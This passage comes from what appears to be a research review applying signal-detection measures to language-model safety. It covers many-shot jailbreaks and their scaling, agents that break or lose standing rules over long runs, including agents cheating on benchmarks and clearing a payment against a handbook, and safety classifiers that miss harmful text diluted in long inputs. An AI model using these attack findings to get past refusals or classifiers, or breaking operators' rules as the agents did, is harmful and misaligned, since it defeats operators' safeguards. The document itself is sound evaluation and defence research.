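If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. C sets the line's height, or intercept, and the exponent α sets how steeply it falls. K is the level that the curve approaches as the number of examples grows.

Ordinary safety training and training aimed at many-shot prompts both raised the intercept but left the exponent about the same. If α is 0.5 and K is zero, a model whose C has doubled still reaches the same likelihood, but with four times as many examples.

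Other teams found the same trend in different models. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already reported it with up to 20 examples. *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger, 2024) tested six small open models in Italian. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

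| Study | Model | Harmful replies, fewest examples | Harmful replies, most examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, deception | Claude 2.0 | 0.4% (1 example) | 73% (205) |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0% (none) | 81% (20) |
| Wei and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 1% (none) | 89% (15) |
| Pernisi and colleagues | Average of six open models | 68% (1) | 84% (32) |
| Ackerman and Panickssery, first set of harmful questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5–8% (none) | 44–46% (48) |

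The ranges in the last row come from two judge models. Pernisi and colleagues tested six models, and one of them, Gemma 2B, seemed to become safer at 32 examples. When they read its replies, they found nonsense that the scorer had counted as safe.

### Why the intercept is not the criterion

Telling a change in the threshold for refusing apart from a loss of sensitivity requires data on both misses and false alarms. Every harmful reply in these curves is a miss, and the curves contain no false alarms, so the intercept can't be read as the threshold or the exponent as a loss of sensitivity. Two models could have identical values of C, α and K even if one still refused as many lures as before and the other had stopped refusing anything.

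The log-likelihood also depends on wording. For full-length replies, Anil and colleagues added up the negative log-probabilities of all the words in the answer, and the totals were around 400 to 560 on the natural-log scale. Such a total has two parts:

−ln P(this reply) = −ln P(complying) − ln P(this wording, if it complies)

Even if a model had a one-in-a-billion chance of complying, the first part would be only 21, so nearly all of the total comes from the wording. Examples in the same style make that wording more likely, so the curve can fall even if the model's willingness to comply stays the same. Pernisi's team divided the total by the number of tokens, which makes long and short replies comparable but still mixes the two parts.

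Two further results suggest that the curves reflect learning from examples in general. Log-likelihoods on six sets of questions unrelated to safety also followed power laws. When Anil's team changed the speaker labels, the intercept moved substantially while the slope stayed about the same, even though the harmfulness of the requests had not changed.

Wording is not a problem in the team's personality tests, where the answer is a single "yes" or "no". But even there, a higher intercept corresponds to a threshold shift whose size depends on the number of examples. Suppose α is 0.5, K is zero and training doubles C from 4 to 8. The log-odds against the harmful answer, ln[(1 − P)/P], then rise by 4.0 after one example but by only 1.0 after 64.

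Not all the tests involve refusal, either. In one, the model should answer a harmless question politely and fails if it replies with an insult. Ackerman and Panickssery also used this test, and found inappropriate replies in 2% of cases without examples and about 97% with 48 examples. The test measures whether replies are polite, not whether the model refuses, so it gives no false-alarm rate even though the questions are harmless.

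Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) interpret the parameters differently in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. In their model, a language model starts with a prior probability for each kind of behavior and updates it with every example. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and concluded that tuning had made harmful behavior less probable at the start but no harder to learn from examples. This result agrees with the finding about intercepts and exponents, but it doesn't identify a criterion, because a lower prior for harmful behavior could occur with any false-alarm rate.

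The shape of the curve doesn't show which mechanism produces it, because different curves fit with similar error. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

### A log-odds model of the examples

The question becomes testable if harmful requests and lures each get their own curve. The log-odds of refusal are ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the refusal rate, so they are zero when the model refuses half the time. Let b(n) be the amount by which n examples lower them:

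log-odds of H after n examples = log-odds of H without examples − b_H(n)

log-odds of F after n examples = log-odds of F without examples − b_F(n)

The gap between the two log-odds measures sensitivity, as d′ does, but assumes logistic distributions instead of normal ones. If b_H and b_F are equal, the gap stays the same and only the criterion moves. If b_H is larger, the gap shrinks, so sensitivity falls.

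Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 30% of lures without examples, and the examples lower its hit rate to 50%. The log-odds of H have then fallen from 2.94 to zero. The false-alarm rate depends on what happened to the lures:

| Effect of the examples | b_H | b_F | H | F | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | – | – | 95% | 30% | 3.79 |
| Equal drop for both | 2.94 | 2.94 | 50% | 2.2% | 3.79 |
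| Half the drop for lures | 2.94 | 1.47 | 50% | 9.0% | 2.32 |
| No drop for lures | 2.94 | 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Automatic compliance on 47% of trials | 2.94 | 0.83 | 50% | 15.8% | 1.67 |

With 200 lures, the four outcomes would produce about 4, 18, 60 and 32 refusals, which are easy to tell apart. The choice of scale matters a little. In the row with equal drops, d′ falls from 2.17 to 2.01 even though the gap in log-odds stays constant, so a change of that size in d′ shouldn't count as a loss of sensitivity.

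The last row is the lapse model from earlier sections, which follows from the theory Wei and colleagues propose. They treat a language model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode, and each harmful example shifts weight toward the harmful mode. Under their assumptions, this weight depends on the replies in the examples and not on the final request. If the harmful mode never refuses, the examples must cut refusals of harmful requests and lures by the same proportion. The gap between the two refusal rates would then shrink, but as with other lapses, this would not mean that the model distinguishes harmful requests from lures less well.

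Plainly harmful requests can separate these accounts. If the model refuses such requests 99.9% of the time without examples, the same drop of 2.94 in the log-odds of refusal would leave the refusal rate at 98%, but automatic compliance on 47% of trials would cut it to 53%.

After 205 examples, Claude 2.0 still refused 61% of violent or hateful requests but only 27% of those involving deception. This is weak evidence that the examples did not simply switch the model into a mode that answers everything, which should have produced similar rates. However, the examples generally came from the same category as the final request, so the two groups of requests followed different examples, which could also explain the gap.

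The same data give a rough b_H(n). For deception, the log-odds of refusal were 4.4 after 8 examples, 2.8 after 16, 1.5 after 32, 0.5 after 64, 0.0 after 128 and −1.0 after 205. Each additional example lowered the log-odds by about 0.2 on average between 8 and 16 examples, but by only about 0.01 between 64 and 128. In Wei's theory as stated, every example adds at least a fixed amount, so the theory needs some form of diminishing returns to fit these data.

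Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) give a formula that allows for this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements, after showing it examples in which the assistant answered as, for instance, a psychopath would. In their formula, the log-odds of an answer that matches the persona after n examples are a constant plus γ·n^(1−α), where γ is the strength of the evidence from each example and α now sets how quickly returns diminish. They also steered Llama by adding a vector to its internal activations, which shifts the constant. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities.

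The formula could serve as b(n) in a refusal test, with γ and α estimated separately for harmful requests and lures. But the persona experiment shows that examples can do more than move a threshold. The persona would answer "yes" to half the statements and "no" to the other half. If the examples had only made the model more likely to say "yes", its answers would have matched the persona's about half the time. With enough examples, they almost always matched, so the model had learned which statements to accept and which to reject. Examples of answered requests might likewise teach a model a new rule for sorting requests, but Bigelow and colleagues didn't test refusals.

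### What refusal examples add

If harmful examples move a threshold in one direction, examples of refusals should move it back. Wei's team tested this by putting one or two refused requests before several kinds of attack. One attack appends a string of optimized text to the request. Vicuna's rate of harmful replies to that attack fell from 60% to 12% with one refusal and 4% with two. For another open model, QWen, the rate fell from 35% to 22% with one refusal and 21% with two.

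They also put refusals before harmful examples in the same prompt, again with Vicuna. The last column, calculated from their rates, shows how much two refusals raise the log-odds of refusal.

| Harmful examples | Harmful replies, no refusals first | Two refusals first | Rise in log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 45% | 36% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 87% | 56% | 1.7 |

Refusals and harmful answers have opposite effects, as a movable criterion predicts. But in the simplest version of the model, two refusals would add the same amount in every row. The test set has about 500 requests, so the difference between 0.4 and 1.7 is too large to come from chance in which requests were chosen, although the choice of examples may have contributed.

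Anil's team found a much smaller effect with far more harmful examples. Putting 20 refusals before 205 harmful examples reduced harmful replies from 61% to 54%, a drop of 0.3 in the log-odds of a harmful reply. The refusals were outnumbered and further from the final request than the harmful examples were, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of number and position.

None of this rules out a change in sensitivity. In both studies, the refused requests were harmful, so the examples may have helped the model recognize harmful requests. That would raise the hit rate without making the model refuse more lures. Wei's team checked performance on harmless tasks and found little change. For example, Vicuna's average on a set of language-understanding tasks went from 70.3 to 69.8. But models seldom refuse such tasks, so the scores are weak evidence about the threshold.

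The direction of the effect also differs between models. In Jordan's experiments, one refusal on an unrelated subject made Claude Opus 5 more likely to answer the next request and Claude Haiku 4.5 less likely.

### The missing control conditions

None of these six research teams reports how often a model refuses lures after harmful examples. Anil's team came close in one training experiment, for which they built prompts with all eight combinations of harmless or harmful example requests, example answers and final requests. They trained on all eight but evaluated only four, in which the final request and reply matched the example requests and answers in harmfulness. They therefore never tested a harmless request after answers to harmful ones. Their harmless requests also came from ordinary helpfulness data, so they were not lures.

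Ackerman and Panickssery used more suitable items. They measured refusals on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sound dangerous, but without placing any examples before the requests. Running the same 400 requests after their harmful examples would give both H and F.

A full test would place the same harmful requests and lures after each of these contexts:

| Context before the test item | What it controls for |
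|---|---|
| Nothing | Starting values of H and F |
| Unrelated prose | Length |
| Harmless requests with answers | Length and a record of always answering |
| Harmful requests with answers | The many-shot condition itself |
| Harmful requests with refusals | The presence of harmful requests |

Harmless examples test whether a long run of answers lowers refusals whatever the requests were about. If they lower H and F as much as harmful examples do, the harmful content isn't responsible for the drop. The refusal condition keeps the harmful requests but replaces the answers with refusals. Refusals tend to be shorter than answers, so researchers can match either the number of examples or the total length, and it would be best to run both versions.

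More examples don't necessarily make the test more informative. For deception, the log-odds of refusal fell by roughly 6.5 between 1 and 205 examples. An equal drop for lures would lower their refusal rate from 30% to 0.06%, or about one refusal in 1,600, so a test of ordinary size would find none. Researchers should therefore include numbers of examples at which the hit rate is still between 50% and 80%. Using the earlier formula for the number of items, a test would then need about 180 lures per context at a hit rate of 50%, and about 250 at 80%, to distinguish an equal drop for lures from one half as large.

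The researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct response to a lure that follows dozens of harmful exchanges. Some developers may want the model to refuse everything at that point. To measure sensitivity to the final request, the researchers still have to count a refusal of a lure as a false alarm, but they can note in the report that the refusal may be good policy. They again need a separate column for blocks by a safety classifier, because a classifier that flags every prompt because of the harmful examples in it would put both H and F at 100%, however well the model could distinguish the final requests.

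## Following standing rules through long conversations and agent runs

An operator's standing rules might require an agent to log every refund or forbid it to share customers' addresses, and the operator expects the agent to follow them throughout the conversation. Several tests show compliance with such rules falling as conversations get longer. Like a refusal rate on harmful requests, a compliance rate is incomplete because it leaves out the turns on which the rule didn't apply.

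### Rule-following as detection

We can treat rule-following as a detection task in which applying the rule is the "yes" response. The signals are turns where the rule applies, and each needs a matched turn that looks similar but falls outside the rule.

| Rule | Hit | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: don't quote prices to customers who haven't verified their account | Withholds the price from an unverified customer | Withholds it from a verified customer |
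| Requirement: give the emergency number to anyone who reports a gas leak | Gives the number to someone who smells gas | Gives it to someone asking about a gas bill |

A model follows a prohibition by holding back and a requirement by acting. Testing both kinds of rule can therefore show whether a model has become more ready to act or less inclined to apply rules at all.

| Change in a long context | Prohibitions | Requirements |
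|---|---|---|
| Readier to act | H and F fall | H and F rise |
| Less inclined to apply any rule | H and F fall | H and F fall |
| Worse at telling when a rule applies, k unchanged | H falls, F stays the same | H falls, F stays the same |
| Rule lost from the context | H and F meet at the rate the model shows without the rule | H and F meet at the rate the model shows without the rule |

Many tests use rules such as "never use bullet points", which apply on every turn and so leave no room for false alarms. To make false alarms possible, a researcher can limit the rule to certain turns ("no bullet points in messages to the client"), have the user revoke it partway through, or use a rule with exceptions. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tests professional exceptions to default rules and counts both kinds of error: 3.5% of the relevant responses ignored an exception that applied, and 1.3% invoked one that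 didn't.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports hit and false-alarm rates at two context lengths. In one example, a user mentions early in a dialogue that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi and later says they have arrived, so the model should remind them about the cello. In the matched dialogue, the driver has already reminded the user, so the model should not mention it. The dialogues averaged 2,500 tokens, and the team extended them to 40,000 with unrelated conversation. The table shows GPT-4.1's rates, with d′, c and k calculated from them using the log-linear correction.

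| Type of dialogue | H | F | d′ | c | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a situation, user asked for a reminder | 100% → 80.6% | 26.8% → 26.8% | 3.22 → 1.46 | −1.00 → −0.12 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Tracking a situation, no request | 57.4% → 31.5% | 17.6% → 16.7% | 1.10 → 0.48 | 0.37 → 0.72 | 0.92 → 0.96 |
| Applying the user's own rules, no request | 96.2% → 90.2% | 21.8% → 30.8% | 2.51 → 1.77 | −0.48 → −0.39 | 0.77 → 0.50 |

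Sensitivity fell in all three rows. In the first two, GPT-4.1 spoke up about as often as before when it should have stayed silent, so k hardly moved. In the third, hits fell and false alarms rose, so c barely changed. Each drop in d′ exceeds its margin of error, even if we treat the two lengths as separate samples. Lapses that end in silence fit the second row poorly. They would have cut false alarms from 19 to about 10 in 108 dialogues, but there were 18.

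The newer GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, also had fewer hits and more false alarms in the longer dialogues, but even in the short ones it spoke up on more than half of the turns that called for silence. Measuring only hits would have made it look nearly perfect.

### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared the two kinds of rule in 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each model played an assistant debugging a web application. On turn 2 it read a policy file with eight formatting rules: three requirements and five prohibitions. The user then continued the investigation and asked for a detailed incident report on turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. A program checked the report against each rule.

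Gamage's main result is that Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. Those figures come from one prohibition and one requirement. The table gives results for all eight rules, with each percentage based on 30 trials.

| Rule for Mistral Large 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
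| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Never use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The pattern resembles a shift toward acting, in which a model becomes more likely to produce forbidden bullet points and code blocks and keeps producing the required incident number. Nemotron 120B, one of the three other models with results for each rule, fits this better in one respect, because its compliance with the requirements started low enough to rise. Between turns 5 and 10, its compliance with the three requirements rose from 37–57% to 83–100%, while its compliance with the rule against bullet points fell from 77% to 43%. But compliance with the bullet-point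 rule then varied between 43% and 63% without a steady trend.

Compliance with requirements may have declined even where the measured rate stayed at 100%. On the z scale, Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell by 1.05 units between turns 5 and 16. If its true compliance with the incident-number rule began at 99.9% and fell by the same amount, it would end at 97.9%, and 30 trials would contain no failures slightly more than half the time. The two rules could therefore have weakened equally.

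The bullet-point and incident-number rules also differ in difficulty, although Gamage labels them equally hard without a supporting measurement. Models habitually use bullet points in technical reports, whereas including the incident number only requires copying a short string. Longer reports also make the bullet-point ban easier to break, because a single bullet violates it, and the number requirement easier to meet, because the number only has to appear once. If each paragraph independently has a 5% chance of containing a bullet, a 5-paragraph report has a 77% chance of complying with the ban and a 15-paragraph report has a 46% chance, even with no change in the model.

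The model's own earlier replies may also matter. Each reply that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy, and so does each reply that breaks the bullet-point rule. Gamage calls this the study's main open question but favors another explanation, that the policy file gets less attention as text accumulates. However, all eight rules are in that file, so less attention to it should weaken requirements as well, unless something like the model's earlier replies sustains them.

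A fairer comparison would use the same act for both kinds of rule. One set of conversations could require bullet points in messages to the client and forbid them in messages to colleagues, and another set could reverse this. Habit and difficulty would then balance out, and each rule would have turns where it doesn't apply.

Gamage also tried to separate length from content. In half of the main trials, the model received about 10,000 tokens describing 20 cloud-computing tools. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, further trials replaced these with slightly longer but equally complex descriptions of neutral monitoring tools. The cloud tools raised the share of trials with at least one broken rule by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini and 7.3 for Llama. The neutral tools raised it by 38% as much for Gemini and not at all for Llama, and Gamage concludes that content matters more than length.

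That conclusion is less certain than the percentages make it seem. With 180 trials in each group, Llama's 7.3-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so there may be no increase to explain. The outcome also combines requirements with prohibitions, and there are no published results for individual rules for either model. Mistral was never tested with the neutral padding, so the comparison can't explain its decline.

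Other studies don't find prohibitions to be generally weaker. In *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents, agents failed to follow rules that require an action or set a minimum 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for rules that forbid an action or set a maximum. These are overall failure rates, so they don't rule out a difference that appears only late in a conversation, but they are evidence against treating a ban on bullet points as typical of all prohibitions.

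### Fifty turns with changing rules

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) used a more varied set of 1,446 rules extracted from real conversations. It tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations. In some, one rule held throughout. In others, the user set three rules at once, added rules over time, replaced old rules with new ones, or mixed additions and replacements at random.

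Accuracy for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by up to 12% when conversations had a single rule, when rules were replaced, and when they changed at random. It fell by 25% when conversations started with three rules and by 40% when rules accumulated. The average model did much worse, losing 26% with only a single rule. A reply counted as correct only if it followed every active rule, so accuracy would drop as rules accumulated even if models followed each rule just as often.

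When a new rule replaced an old one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. The decline therefore seems to depend on how much text has come since the user stated the rule. Neither conversation length alone nor a general loss of ability in long contexts can explain it. However, accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than at the start, so the earlier conversation still had some effect.

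Some models may have lost the rule. When a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, which could include the only statement of the rule. Average accuracy still fell by 27% in the conversations with random changes, where this can't have happened because the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns.

SEQUOR reports no false-alarm rate, but one could be calculated from the conversations in which the user replaces a rule. A model that still follows the old rule after the change is making a false alarm. Canaverde and colleagues had already removed rules that models tend to satisfy by default, so accidental compliance should be fairly rare. Scoring the existing replies against the old rules would show whether models apply rules less readily over a conversation or confuse current rules with expired ones.

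Zhu and Yuan (2026) ran a small test of this kind in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. In 35 dialogues where the user had revoked or changed a rule, the models followed the old version only once. When a reminder still listed the old rule, they followed it in 26, so restating rules can cause false alarms as well as hits. The test didn't compare dialogues of different lengths.

### Rules that models can recite and still break

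In their main experiment, published in October 2026, Zhu and Yuan tested whether models remembered a rule separately from whether they followed it. They gave seven models one standing rule each and continued the conversation for up to 12 turns. They then split it into two branches, one in which the model answered the user's next question and one in which it had to restate the rule. Of the 79 answers that broke the rule, 70 came from conversations in which the model could still state it. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of these failures, but the share was similar without it, at 27 of 32.

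The 70 cases overstate how often models broke a rule they could recite, because an answer could also fail by not properly answering the question. In a separate check of 70 answers, Zhu and Yuan scored rule-following and answer quality individually. Of the 30 answers that failed, 17 had followed the rule. Average success also fell only slightly, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12.

A longer test of the other six models gives a clearer example. At turn 50 they could state every numerical rule, such as a word count, but followed only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved counting within the reply. If a model tries to write exactly 50 words and writes 53, the error belongs in the separate column for failed attempts, because neither a threshold nor a loss of memory explains it.

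*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) measured the same gap under pressure. In its DriftBench test, seven models wrote research proposals from a brief with five to eight hard constraints. Over six turns, the user pressed for changes such as "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component". A run counts as "knows but violates" if the model restated the brief correctly in a separate branch but stretched or broke at least one constraint in its final proposal.

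The rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B when Claude Opus 4.6 judged the proposals, and from 42.1% to 98.7% when GPT-5.4 did. The judges differed mainly in strictness. Most proposals scored 3 or 4 on a scale of 0 to 4, and anything below 4 counted as a violation, so slightly stricter scoring added many violations. Pressure lowered adherence under both judges.

DriftBench can't show an effect of context length, because even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. The timing of the violations suggests that pressure caused them instead. Under the Opus judge, Gemini Flash-Lite violated a constraint in 42.1% of runs on the first turn, before any pressure, and in 78.9% right after the first request for changes. The rate then rose only to 86.8% by turn 5. Models under pressure also included more methodological elements in their proposals,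 averaging 14.6 compared with 9.7 in single-turn proposals. They broke resource limits most often (19.8%) and prohibitions least often (2.5%).

This looks like a greater readiness to act, with models giving the latest request more weight than the brief. To confirm it, Kruthof would need to test matched briefs with limits loose enough to allow the requested additions. If models also kept their proposals small less often under those briefs, false alarms would have fallen along with hits.

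A model that can state a rule when asked still has the rule available, but the question also reminds it of the rule. In an ordinary turn, the model has to notice without a reminder that the rule applies to what it is about to do, decide to apply it, and then carry it out. Psychologists study a similar problem in people as prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right moment. Someone who forgets to post a letter while walking past the mailbox can usually say, if asked, that they meant to post it.

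*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) presents a design for an agent's memory with separate steps for keeping an intention and recognizing when to act on it. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models followed formatting rules less reliably during demanding tasks, even though the rules stayed in the context. The paper suggests that the task crowds out the rule, but this is a hypothesis because the experiment didn't measure the model's internal states.

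In *TriggerBench*, GPT-4o answered at least 98% of direct questions about the earlier facts correctly in contexts of up to 100,000 tokens, but the share of dialogues in which it spoke up unprompted fell from over 90% to under 40%. A competing request can also make a model less likely to speak up, even in a short context. In the short situation-tracking dialogues where the user had asked for a reminder, GPT-4.1 always gave it when the user's last message made no other request, but only 60.2% of the time when that message also asked for something else.

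GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate, or how often it spoke up unnecessarily, stayed about the same in long contexts, which suggests that it mainly had trouble noticing when a rule applied. A recall test alone could not have shown this, because a model that can recite a rule may still break it for either of two reasons. It may fail to notice that the rule applies, which lowers sensitivity or appears as a lapse, or it may notice and go ahead anyway, which looks like a shifted threshold.

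Some agents clearly notice a rule and still break it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) reports that agents that break a handbook's standing rules often find the relevant section, quote it, run the required check and then act against the result. In one case, an agent had to confirm that the company's controller had approved certain payments. It retrieved every fact it needed but treated someone else as the controller in its reasoning and cleared an item. Such cases suggest readiness to act or faulty reasoning rather than lost information. The paper concludes that a rule's influence decays with distance, but an agent that has just quoted a rule has it nearby in its context.

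### When the rule is gone

When an agent works for hours, information can disappear from its context. As the context fills up, the software running the agent typically has a model summarize the work, then discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined which rules survived compaction in tasks where agents rebuilt a program from scratch. Three rules against cheating appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them and the tenth about two, even though the model was told to keep constraints when summarizing. The losses accumulate because each new summary starts from the previous one.

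Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The resulting summaries omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what features to build, but 36.8% of those about what the agent should leave alone and 35.9% of those about how it should work. An agent can often recover a missing feature requirement from its files, but it can't recover an instruction like "don't touch the login page" if that was only in the conversation.

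Losing a rule has the same effect as a lapse that lasts for the rest of the run. If an agent never applies a prohibition after losing it, H and F fall by the same proportion, as they do with other lapses that end in compliance. A researcher can check whether lost rules caused the fall by reading the summaries and calculating the rates separately for runs that kept the rule.

When an agent loses a rule and also breaks it, the loss may not have caused the violation. In the program-building runs, cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it, so the violation may cause the loss.

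OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) also describes a memory problem. While working on a model built to run autonomously for very long periods, the company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Training for better recall of instructions produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts". The memory problem could be consistent with the finding that most failures occur with recall intact, if models recite rules perfectly in short tests but forget them on much longer runs. DriftBench lasted six turns and Zhu and Yuan's longest test lasted 50, while OpenAI describes work that can go on for hours, days or even weeks.

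OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't explain how it measured remembering. If it asked models to restate their instructions, the failures point to lost information. If it counted broken instructions, the models could just as well have failed to notice that an instruction applied or become more willing to act. The training's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because practice on long runs could have taught the model to keep rules in its summaries, to check them before acting, or to hold back more often. If it learned to hold back more often, it would also do so on turns where its instructions allowed it to act, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the trained model holds back on those turns.

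## Testing the diagnosis by changing the system

OpenAI made its models more reliable on long runs by training them for better recall, but this didn't show why they had failed. Researchers learn more from a fix when they predict beforehand how it should change the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

Changing the threshold moves a system along its ROC curve, whereas restoring evidence that a long context has weakened moves the system to a higher curve, so H can rise while F stays the same. The table gives predictions for repairs that researchers have tried or proposed.

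| Repair | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the threshold | Rises | Rises | Unchanged |
| Making the harmful passage stand out | Rises | Unchanged | Rises |
| Classifying each part of a text separately | Rises | Rises with the number of parts | Could go either way |
| Restating a rule that the model has stopped applying at the right moments | Rises | Unchanged | Rises |
| Training on harmful requests alone | Rises | Probably rises | Uncertain |

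The repair that matches the cause should restore both rates, to 95% and 10% in the running example. Other repairs can restore H alone, so a normal hit rate after a repair doesn't identify the cause. Suppose only the threshold has moved, so that H is 60% and F is 0.4%. Strengthening the evidence until d′ reaches 4.31 would bring H back to 95% but leave F at 0.4%.

### Steering the criterion

Dong and colleagues tried to move the criterion by itself. They trained a probe on each model's "yes" and "no" answers to the FlipAct questions about tools, which gave them a direction in the model's activations. They then added this direction while the model worked on When2Call, a test with 600 examples. The model should call a tool in half of them and do something else, such as ask a question, in the other half.

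Mistral-24B's share of tool calls rose from 37% to 55%, and its c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. In the other four models, c fell by 0.03 to 0.19. The team had chosen the steering strength that lowered c the most while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value, so this test couldn't have shown a large loss of sensitivity. Mistral-24B may have lost a little sensitivity, because its accuracy fell by 3.2 points even though c moved closer to zero. With equal numbers of both kinds of example, that move should raise accuracy if d′ stays the same.

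Self-distillation gives better evidence. The team trained four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of their own steered copies, then tested them without steering. On new FlipAct questions, all four were more ready to act than before, and none showed a significant change in sensitivity, though two of the four sensitivity estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest change. On five other tests, the area under the ROC curve stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

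Accuracy also changed as expected from a threshold shift. Models that had been too reluctant to act gained up to six points, while those that had been too ready to act mostly lost up to four points or stayed about the same. Mistral-24B lost about ten points on one test where it already acted on nearly every example that called for it. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity on FlipAct as well as moving the criterion, but the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to other tests.

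Part of the shift from distillation was a preference for the word "yes", since most of the shift reversed when "no" meant acting. But on two tests without yes-or-no answers, two distilled models still shifted more than copies trained only to favor "yes".

These experiments tested decisions to act. They did not test refusals of harmful requests in long contexts, but the same method could be used there. A researcher would find a direction that changes refusals on short inputs, apply it to long inputs until H recovers, and then measure F. If F also returned to its short-input value, a threshold shift would account for the decline in H.

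### Classifying long texts in pieces

If dilution hides harmful passages from safety classifiers, splitting the text into smaller pieces should make those passages detectable again. Chen and colleagues split each input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, classified every chunk separately, and flagged the whole input if any chunk was flagged. Their final version chooses the chunk size according to the input's length and type.

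They report the results as F1, which combines recall and precision in one score. Averaged over six classifiers, F1 fell from 82.7 on the shortest inputs to 40.2 on the longest without chunking, and from 85.0 to 79.4 with chunking.

However, F1 is a poor guide to the cause because it can stay high when false alarms are frequent. About 58% of the inputs in this test are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 73.3. The next table uses fixed chunk sizes, for which the paper gives false-alarm rates at each length. The hit rates for chunked inputs are calculated from F1 and the false-alarm rate, F. All values are rough because they average over six classifiers.

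| Input | F1 | H | F | d′ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words, whole | 82.7 | 79% | 15% | 1.84 | 1.05 |
| 32,768 words, whole | 40.2 | 29% | 16% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 32,768 words, 64 chunks | 77.5 | 79% | 35% | 1.21 | 0.39 |
| 32,768 words, 512 chunks | 76.1 | 95% | 75% | 0.96 | −0.69 |

The two chunk sizes have almost the same F1, but the smaller chunks cause more than twice as many false alarms. With 64 chunks, the hit rate (H) returns to its short-input value, but the false-alarm rate (F) does not. Sensitivity recovers a little over half of what it lost, which supports dilution as a cause. The threshold for flagging an input also drops sharply.

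That drop comes from the rule for combining chunks. If each harmless chunk has a probability f of being flagged, and the chunks are independent, an input with N harmless chunks has a false-alarm rate of

F = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If each chunk has a 1% false-alarm rate, the rate for the whole input is 47% with 64 chunks and 99% with 512. Holding the whole-input rate to 1% with 64 chunks would require a per-chunk rate f of about 0.016%, which means raising the threshold for each chunk from 2.33 to 3.60. With a d′ of 2.93 for single chunks, a classifier would then catch 25% of harmful chunks instead of 73%. Chunking removes dilution but gives harmless text many more chances to set off an alarm, much like the Gemini probe that takes the highest running average.

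The measured false-alarm rates are lower than this formula gives at 1% per chunk. They are probably also lower than an operator would see on real documents, because the team had screened its filler text with classifiers. With chunking, one passage that would have failed that screening is enough to flag a whole document.

Chunking also led all six classifiers to flag every many-shot prompt, but that set contained no safe prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would have done equally well.

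### Sharpening attention

The team's second repair, attention sharpening, leaves the text whole. It scales up the attention scores in the heads that best pick out harmful passages, so that whatever already gets the most attention in those heads gets even more. Sharpening can be applied without knowing where the harmful passage is, unlike the team's earlier intervention, which raised the hit rate by increasing attention to that passage directly. If weak attention causes the misses, sharpening should raise the hit rate H with little change in the false-alarm rate F.

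The following values cover all eight lengths. H is calculated from F1 and precision and may be a few points too low.

| Method | H | F | d′ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers | 53% | 16.9% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Chunking | 84% | 29.4% | 1.53 | 0.54 |
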